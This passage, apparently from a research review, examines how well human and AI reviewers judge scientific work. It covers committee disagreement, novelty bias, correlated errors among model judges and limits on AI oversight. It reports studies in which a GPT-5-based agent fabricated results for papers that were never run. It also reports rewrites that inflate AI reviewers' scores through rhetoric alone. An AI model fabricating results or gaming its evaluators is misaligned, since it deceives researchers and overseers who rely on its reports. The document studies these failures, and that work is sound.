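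Human reviewers also miss many visible flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a general medical journal read a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none.

Detection rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on which errors the experimenters planted. The subtle errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) include replacing "effect" with "affect" and breaking a cross-reference to a section. Missing these is weak evidence about a reviewer's ability to judge an experiment. Some planted flaws may not be flaws at all. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts methodological faults into the designs of published machine-learning experiments. People then compare the original with the altered version to check whether the change makes the design worse, since it could be a defensible choice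 or the original could already have had the same fault.

### Papers without experiments

Fabrication is the extreme case of this problem, because an author who invents the data can make them fit the text. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It made up results and presented them using one or more of five techniques, such as claiming extraordinary gains, choosing weak methods for comparison, or adding precise-looking statistics. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues had set the acceptance threshold using real submissions to ICLR 2025.

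The reviewers accepted some of the fabricated papers, but the reported acceptance rates conflict. The 2025 text gives rates of up to 82.0%, depending on the technique and the threshold. The abstract of the conference version (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 18%, although Liu and colleagues cite that version for the higher figure.

Each version reports that reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. So if a system keeps only the score, a problem that an evaluator notices may have no effect on selection.

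Jiang and colleagues also asked the models just to say whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, without reviewing it. The set had 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. OpenAI's o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones, which is an accuracy of 57% by the formula above. The other two models scored 45% and 56%. All three are 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at finding inconsistent numbers, though a more careful forger could make the numbers consistent.

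### Ideas that someone has tried and ideas that nobody has

A description of a research idea may not reveal whether there is any experience behind it. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) trace how ideas change during a project. In one of their cases, researchers wanted to generate text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. They concluded from their first results that a model easily learns to copy words from a table but cannot learn to write fluent language from so little data. They therefore kept the copying part of their design and replaced the language part with a model already trained on other text. Someone who had run no experiments could have proposed the same combination without knowing which problem it solved.

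In a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, Li and Chen compared the version that a project team had carried out with a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten of the pairs. Letting the judge retrieve other texts did not prevent this. It could use published literature to check whether an idea was new or plausible, but that literature would not normally include the failed first attempt that had shaped the tested version.

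A coin toss would have favoured the rewrite in about 13 of the 26 pairs, and with so few pairs it is unclear whether the judge could tell the versions apart. The judge was not necessarily wrong each time it preferred a rewrite, because some of the rewrites might have worked better if anyone had tried them. But this is still a problem for the lab, because only the tested idea comes with evidence and the score does not reflect that.

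### Feedback from a judge that lacks the source

Besides choosing among finished candidates, evaluators write reviews that research agents use to revise their work. A judge with missing information can make that work worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where a model must follow instructions with checkable constraints, such as a length limit. A program counted how many constraints the answers met after revision.

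| Feedback to the model | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the constraints that failed | 90% |

The model did better with no report than with a report from a judge that did not know the requirements. Each further round of feedback made the result worse. Such a judge can still produce fluent criticism, for example by asking for more detail in an answer that was supposed to be short, and the model will often comply.

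The main experiment was unusually harsh, because real judges usually see at least the user's request. In another test, the judge saw the request but not the constraints, and its feedback did nearly as much damage. In question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source text, the revised answers were also worse than the originals. In arithmetic, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

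The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 numerical predictions before running the experiments, though in a private repository. They tested 81 of these, and 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met the threshold set for them. None of the experiments involved research papers. The closest equivalent in research would be a reviewer who tells an agent to drop an odd-looking control experiment, not knowing that an earlier run had shown why it was needed.

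### What submitted logs can add

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper by an automated research system, and that developers keep these records for every stage of the work. The best evidence for this is their audit, in which the same auditor's score rose from near chance to 81.5% when it had the logs and code.

Logs can be very long, and people who read them may misinterpret what an agent did. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem of length, as well as storage costs and the difficulty of disclosing how proprietary systems work, but note that an AI auditor can read the logs, as theirs did. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues also suggest that length need not stop a judge from finding errors. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text. Hiding the right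 source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

Those sources were far shorter than the records of an agent's week of work, and the relevant part was the text closest to the claims being checked. Shortening a log this way could miss the flaws that matter most here. If a paper reports only one of 100 runs, a search for log entries that resemble its claims will tend to return that run. An auditor looking for selective reporting would do better to list every run first and then check which ones appear in the paper.

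A log can also omit information that an evaluator needs. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss flaws that never show up in the logs or code. Suppose someone runs the same agent ten times, likes the tenth result and submits its paper with a full and accurate log of that run. The log would not show the other nine attempts. To rule this out, a journal would need a record of every attempt, started before the results were known and preferably kept by someone other than the author. A log summarised by the agent has the same weakness as a paper, because the agent decided what to include.

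Some evidence is missing because nobody collected it. If an agent never compared its method with a simple alternative, even a perfect log will show only that the comparison did not take place. Code is more useful here because the lab can use it to run the missing comparison, or run it on test data the agent has never had access to. The result does not depend on anyone's account of the original work.

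## Which kinds of research do human and AI reviewers favour?

Reviewers can also choose badly when they have all the evidence, because they still have to decide how much each merit counts. Suppose two of the lab's hundred methods come with full logs and code. One made a model slightly more honest in twenty careful tests. The other used a new approach and worked in two tests out of three. Reviewers may disagree about which is better. Differences in personal taste add only random error, but if nearly all reviewers lean the same way, the error is systematic and the lab will keep losing the same kind of research.

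### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS experiments measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first one, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and gave both the same tenth of the submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, 43 got different decisions. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists.

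In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reproduces the 23.0% figure in a simulation based on ICLR reviews, so NeurIPS is probably not unusual.

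The committees agreed least on the most selective decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how often one committee would have rejected a paper that the other accepted if the conference had taken fewer or more papers.

| Papers counted as accepted | Share accepted | Rejected by the other committee | If both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
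| Accepted papers, minus those marked as borderline | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers, plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The first row covers only 29 papers from one committee and 25 from the other, with three in common, and broad appeal also influenced those choices. But the result fits the earlier point that a score can separate weak papers from decent ones and still be little help in picking the best of the decent ones.

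The disagreement was only partly about taste. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers that had received different decisions, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. But some committees knew about the same contribution and limitations and valued them differently. Even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed with each other about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers in a survey at the same conference.

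Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. In about 6,000 scores from 2014, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation once leniency was removed. A simulation with this split and three reviewers per paper predicted that a new committee would accept about 62% of the accepted papers again. The 2014 result was about 50%, which was compatible with the prediction because the sample was small. The larger 2021 sample gave 49%, which suggests that personal opinion accounts for more than half of the variation or that later stages of review add noise.

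### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree without choosing well. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, so they compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later, on a logarithmic scale.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. Part of this difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. If scores were normally distributed and had the same underlying relationship to citations for all papers, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones, which is still higher than 0.05. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but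 bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

For accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (correlation 0.25). Reviewers' marks for which papers might have a major impact were a weaker predictor (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to cite. Citations are a proxy too, and may reflect clarity or fashion more than correctness.

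Cortes and Lawrence also argue that some inconsistency is useful. Reviewers' mistakes may do less harm when they vary, because a paper that one committee undervalues can succeed with the next. If most reviewers share a preference, an unusual paper doesn't get that second chance.

### Experts and novel proposals in a grant competition

Reviewers may share a preference of this kind against highly novel work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school that was inviting proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was rating it.

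The study measured closeness and novelty using the keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. An evaluator was close to a proposal if its keywords resembled those of the evaluator's own publications. A proposal was novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The difference between the closest and the most distant evaluator was about 0.9 points, after allowing for how generous each evaluator was and how good each proposal seemed overall. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, closeness itself must have lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's weaknesses, whereas its potential benefits are obvious to everyone. If a lab sends each candidate to the specialist closest to its field, candidates in fields with many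 specialists may score lower for reasons unrelated to their quality.

The most novel proposals also got lower scores. A linear fit estimates that the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel one, with a standard error of 0.64. But the actual relationship was curved. Small increases in novelty raised scores when novelty was low, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

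The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, which limited this analysis to 689 scores. They still could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Even if they are, low scores could mislead a funder that wants breakthroughs, because a group with a lower average can still contain more of the very best proposals if its quality varies more.

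### What language models praise and criticise

Language models seem to look for novelty in a one-sided way. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models review almost 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. They then sorted every strength and weakness by topic, such as validity, novelty, clarity or impact, and compared the models' points with those that had mattered to the human experts.

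The models and the experts often praised the same papers for novelty, with an agreement of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of the three models reported in detail. Agreement on criticisms of validity was 0.95, partly because nearly every review contains one. Agreement on criticisms for lack of novelty was at most 0.12, because the models rarely made this criticism when the experts did. An unoriginal paper may therefore escape criticism when a model reviews it, which fits the finding from *HindSight* that a judge overvalued ideas that merely sounded new.

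The models were also lenient. Of the eight, all now old, GPT-4o recommended rejection most often, for 28% of these rejected papers, while one Llama model did so for less than 1%. The leniency depends on the set-up, however. The AI Scientist's reviewer, also based on GPT-4o, rejected more than two thirds of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Shin and colleagues left out accepted papers, so a model that rejected everything would have looked perfect in their test. They also compared only the categories of the points and did not check whether the points were right.

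Diogo Machado (2026), in *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty*, compared human and GPT-4o selections among 139 Austrian grant proposals. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered novel, and GPT-4o was not. This does not necessarily contradict Boudreau and colleagues, because the two studies define novelty differently. Machado used human ratings, and a reviewer who likes a proposal may call it novel for that reason. Boudreau and colleagues used unusual pairs of keywords, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Machado's result shows that GPT-4o did not share the human preference for novelty, but it does not establish that GPT-4o chose worse proposals.

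Some funders already let models influence such choices. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses them to sort applications. Two human experts briefly check the proposals with the lowest model scores, and the foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if both experts also find it weak. A novel proposal that the model undervalues can therefore still get a full review if either expert sees its merit.

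### The same results in different words

An evaluator may also respond to how a paper presents its results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, using 120 ICLR 2026 submissions chosen to cover a wide range of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in twelve ways, each time changing one of six features of its presentation in one of two directions. The models were told to keep the methods, results and scientific meaning the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

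| Feature changed | Average change in overall score, first version | Average change, second version |
|---|---|---|
| More or less emphasis on how results compare with other methods | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Bolder or more cautious claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broader or narrower framing of where the results apply | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Contributions listed prominently or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 |
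| More formal or plainer technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| More complex or simpler vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Bold descriptions scored an average of 0.54 points higher than cautious descriptions of the same novelty. Emphasis on comparisons made a difference of 0.59 points and changed the probability of at least a weak acceptance by an average of 13 percentage points. Complicated vocabulary made almost no difference.

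The reviewers varied a great deal. Averaged over the six versions in the second column, Claude Sonnet 5's scores fell by about a third of a point and GPT-5.5's hardly changed. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make them less sensitive to wording. Low original scores tended to rise after rewriting, and high ones tended to fall. Random error alone would produce some of this, since a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually score higher on a second reading.

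Applying all six favourable changes at once produced substantial gains when Opus did the rewriting and almost none when GPT-5.5 did. A second rewrite guided by a review was not consistently better than one without a review.

The content may have changed, because the rewriting models could alter captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only fixed elements such as citations, equations and code. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that clarity is a legitimate merit, so some of the higher scores may be deserved. But claiming novelty more boldly doesn't make the work more novel, and a lab that ranks its candidates by such scores will favour agents that write boldly. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people are less easily influenced.

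### Do AI reviewers prefer AI-written work?

Reviewers who use language models seem to be lenient towards weak papers in general, rather than favouring papers whose authors also used them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. These reviewers appeared to favour papers written with the help of language models, but this looked more like general leniency once the analysis allowed for paper quality.

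Leniency towards weak papers can look like favouritism towards AI-assisted ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and strong papers a 7, while AI reviewers give them a 5 and a 6, regardless of who wrote them. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak, they average 4.6 from people and 5.4 from AI. If 40% of the other papers are weak, they average 5.4 from people and 5.6 from AI. AI reviewers then score AI-assisted papers 0.8 points higher than people do, and the other papers only 0.2 points higher, solely because more of the AI-assisted papers are weak.

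Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by a language model had ratings in a narrow range and failed to separate good papers from bad. People who used a model for help were much less lenient. For a lab choosing among AI-written candidates, this compression is a more serious problem than favouritism would be, because a uniform bonus for AI writing would leave the ranking unchanged, while scores that barely differ provide no useful ranking.

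Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, also found little effect from AI assistance when they randomly assigned reviewers and papers at ICML 2026 to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help. Scores, decisions and reviewers' confidence were almost the same under both policies, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where help was allowed. Many reviewers broke the rules, which made the two groups more alike than intended. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported a use that was not permitted. The experiment provides little evidence about reviews that a model writes alone.

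Human panels may reward AI-assisted proposals. At the US National Institutes of Health, proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were more likely to get funding, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026). Once funded, these projects led to more papers but not to more highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI use was not significantly associated with funding or the number of later papers. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* adds that, at both agencies, proposals with stronger signs of AI were more similar to recently funded work in content and wording. If panels are wary of very novel proposals, as Boudreau and colleagues found, that similarity might help explain the advantage at the National Institutes of Health. Researchers who use AI may also differ from others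 in ways that affect funding.

### The case for AI reviewers

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they may now write better reviews than experts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the one they had received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. In one version of the experiment, it had the same instructions as the experts and no other tools.

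Turner (2026) recounts in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair of human and AI reviews, without knowing which was which. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources. The AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

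The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, another big AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers under full review received one AI review alongside the human ones. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors, reviewers and chairs, in 5,834 survey responses, rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest lead was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They were rated worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

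Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. But the survey was voluntary, and authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, compared with 2,500 about human reviews. If people with strong opinions about the AI reviews were more likely to respond, the averages could be too high or too low.

The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington relied on an AI judge, which may share the AI reviewer's preferences. Changing the style of the human reviews would not remove a shared preference for, say, long lists of technical points. He also argues that the former editors could not really judge a review's scientific depth, because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or an assigned reviewer would. An editor who only skims a paper can recognise a specific, well-organised criticism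 without knowing whether it addresses the most important weakness.

Heng Li gives more weight to studies in which authors or reviewers are the judges. In one, by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. He concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not consider AI reviews better. The AAAI-26 survey results mostly contradict this, but Heng Li notes that authors in that survey did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as journals usually require. The most common complaints in the written comments were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. These problems would matter more if authors had to respond to every item.

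*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of published papers, avoids both of his objections to King and Worthington. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each scientist worked in the paper's subfield and judged whether a criticism was correct, significant and supported by evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

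The format may have helped the AI because it limited the AI to five criticisms per paper. Human reviews contained almost nine on average, so a human reviewer who kept only the best five might have scored higher. The scientists also found that AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor problems and had a limited understanding of the usual methods in a subfield.

Studies at individual journals have had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a comparison at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and one at a cardiology journal in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. At *Organization Science*, *More Versus Better* (2026) reports that AI-generated writing in reviews was worse and covered a narrower range of topics than human writing. Reviewers had submitted those reviews to the journal, so some may reflect careless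 use of AI tools.

### Useful reviews and good selections

A reviewer can give authors very useful feedback and still be a poor guide to which paper to keep. Suppose an AI reviewer finds five real problems in each of the lab's hundred methods. Every agent can then improve its method, but the lab knows no more about which one to fund. Similarly, Shin and colleagues found that their models listed about the same number of strengths and weaknesses whatever the paper. Conversely, the system that Wen and colleagues trained to predict which of two ideas would work could help a lab choose without giving any advice.

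Turner accepts King and Worthington's results as evidence about improving papers, but thinks an accountable person should still decide what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better. The studies in this table differ in whether they measured feedback for improving papers or decisions about what to publish.

| Study | Job measured | How |
|---|---|---|
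| Cortes and Lawrence | Selection | Agreement between committees, and later citations |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Selection | Agreement between committees |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Selection | Scores, with the proposals' true quality unknown |
| Shin and colleagues | Both | Match with experts' points and decisions |
| Machado | Selection | Whether choices favoured proposals that people rated as novel |
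| Li and colleagues | Selection | Changes in score after rewriting |
| Sharma and colleagues | Selection | Scores, adjusted for paper quality |
| Kim, Deng and colleagues | Selection | Whether the policy on AI help changed decisions |
| King and Worthington | Useful reviews | Preferences of an AI judge and former editors |
| Biswas and colleagues | Useful reviews | Survey of authors, reviewers and chairs |
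| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | Useful reviews | Experts' ratings of individual criticisms |

The three studies most favourable to AI reviewers all measured how useful the reviews were. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used only published papers, so their study could not test whether reviewers can tell published papers from rejected ones. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 contained no scores or recommendations, and only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

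The AAAI-26 reviews could still be used to test selection, because they cover both rejected and accepted papers. Researchers could use the reviews to rank the papers, then compare that ranking some years from now with what became of them, as Cortes and Lawrence did with the human scores from 2014.

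## Can agreement among evaluators stand in for truth?

A lab without ground truth can still check whether its evaluators agree. It can average the scores of several judges, take a majority vote, or look for contradictions in one judge's answers. The Marquis de Condorcet made the mathematical case for voting in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time.

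Panels cancel some of the errors peculiar to one judge. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five automated judges choose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written to each of 120 school-level maths questions. Selecting answers by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions, about 3 percentage points more than the judges achieved individually. About 37% of the questions had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel still failed on most of the questions it could have got right.

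### What ten judges are worth

Suppose *k* judges are equally good. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error adds up *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by *k*². This gives

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

Adding judges reduces the variance from their independent errors but not the variance from the errors they share. For *k* = 10 judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, the variance of the mean error is 0.64σ², where σ² is the variance of a single judge's error. About 1.6 independent judges (1/0.64) would give the same variance. At this correlation, no number of judges can do better than about 1.7 independent ones (1/0.6).

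In the earlier example of a hundred methods, a single judge with σ = 1 picks a method with a true quality of 1.77 on average, while a perfect judge gets 2.51. Ten judges with independent errors get 2.39. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten judges get only 1.96, and a thousand get 1.98. The same limit applies when someone combines many findings that share a flaw into one judgement about a model's safety.

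A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones, while thirty from the same model were typically worth only 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the set of questions.

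### Two worlds with the same scores

The formula is useful only if the lab knows ρ, which the lab cannot work out from the scores. Suppose three judges score four methods out of 10. Methods A and B have confident write-ups, while C and D have cautious ones.

| Method | Judges' scores | True quality, world 1 | Errors, world 1 | True quality, world 2 | Errors, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (confident) | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 0, +1, −1 | 5 | +3, +4, +2 |
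| B (confident) | 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 0, −1, +1 | 4 | +3, +2, +4 |
| C (cautious) | 5, 4, 6 | 5 | 0, −1, +1 | 8 | −3, −4, −2 |
| D (cautious) | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0, +1, −1 | 7 | −3, −2, −4 |

In world 1 the judges score accurately, and the lab is right to choose A. In world 2 every judge adds three points for a confident write-up and subtracts three for a cautious one, so the lab chooses A even though it is only the third-best method. The scores are identical in both worlds, and so is anything the lab calculates from them, including how much the judges disagree. Adding judges who also prefer confident write-ups would not help, because their scores would fit both worlds too.

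Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding a quantity *h* to each candidate's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error on that candidate leaves all the scores the same. This holds for any *h* that varies from one candidate to another and averages zero. To tell the original qualities from the shifted ones, the lab needs outside evidence, such as results from running the methods, or an assumption about how the judges err.

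Disagreement can even be misleading, because judges' scores can move closer together as their average becomes less reliable. For judges who differ only through their errors, the expected spread of scores around the panel's average is σ²(1 − ρ)(*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of judges, σ² is the variance of each judge's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in a panel of ten, the spread falls from 0.72σ² to 0.09σ², while the variance of the average error rises from 0.28σ² to 0.91σ².

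Comparing the panel with one more judge cannot show whether the panel shares an error, because random noise in that judge's scores would look the same. Two reference judges with independent errors would be enough to distinguish noise from shared error. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have judged the open-ended answers poorly.

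A reference can also share the panel's bias, which hides the error. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure how strongly a reference's errors correlate with the judges' errors, assuming that a single common factor causes the correlation. Every real panel tested failed the preliminary check for whether the method applies.

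### How often models make the same mistake

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations fits a story, and for RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer for the first three datasets.

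| Dataset | Independent votes the panel was worth | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but a lab without an answer key would not know which judge was best. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

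Agreement was still informative. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But they were wrong the other 9.1% of the time, and independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A lab could reasonably use disagreement to decide which results need a closer look, as long as it also checks some results on which the judges agree.

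Some of these items are ambiguous, so the human majority may not be the only defensible answer. Kohli therefore looked separately at 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. On these items, the panel was equivalent to 2.7 independent votes, which suggests that ambiguity explains only a small part of the correlation.

Models often choose the same wrong answer, too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed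 a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

There is less evidence about judgements of research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same papers. The study urges caution because the sample is small. The correlations are also between scores rather than errors, so some of the models' agreement may come from both recognising good papers. Without knowing how good the papers are, nobody can say how much of the 0.49 comes from shared mistakes.

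AI reviewers also tend to repeat each other's points more than human reviewers do. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms than a second person would. This matters most if all the AI reviewers miss the same flaw.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

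### Do stronger models share more of their mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 found that they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured

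κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

which is zero for models with independent errors and one for models that always agree. Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

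Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern on their leaderboards, even after allowing for models that shared a developer or a basic design. Errors in the answer keys might explain some of it. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, two perfect models will appear to make the same mistakes on that 2%, while weaker models will also make many other errors that differ.

Newer evidence is less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1 significantly more often than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, also did so more often than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12 questions stumped both Opus and GPT-4.1, too few to show whether the trend has stopped.

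A higher correlation does not mean that stronger models make more shared mistakes in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

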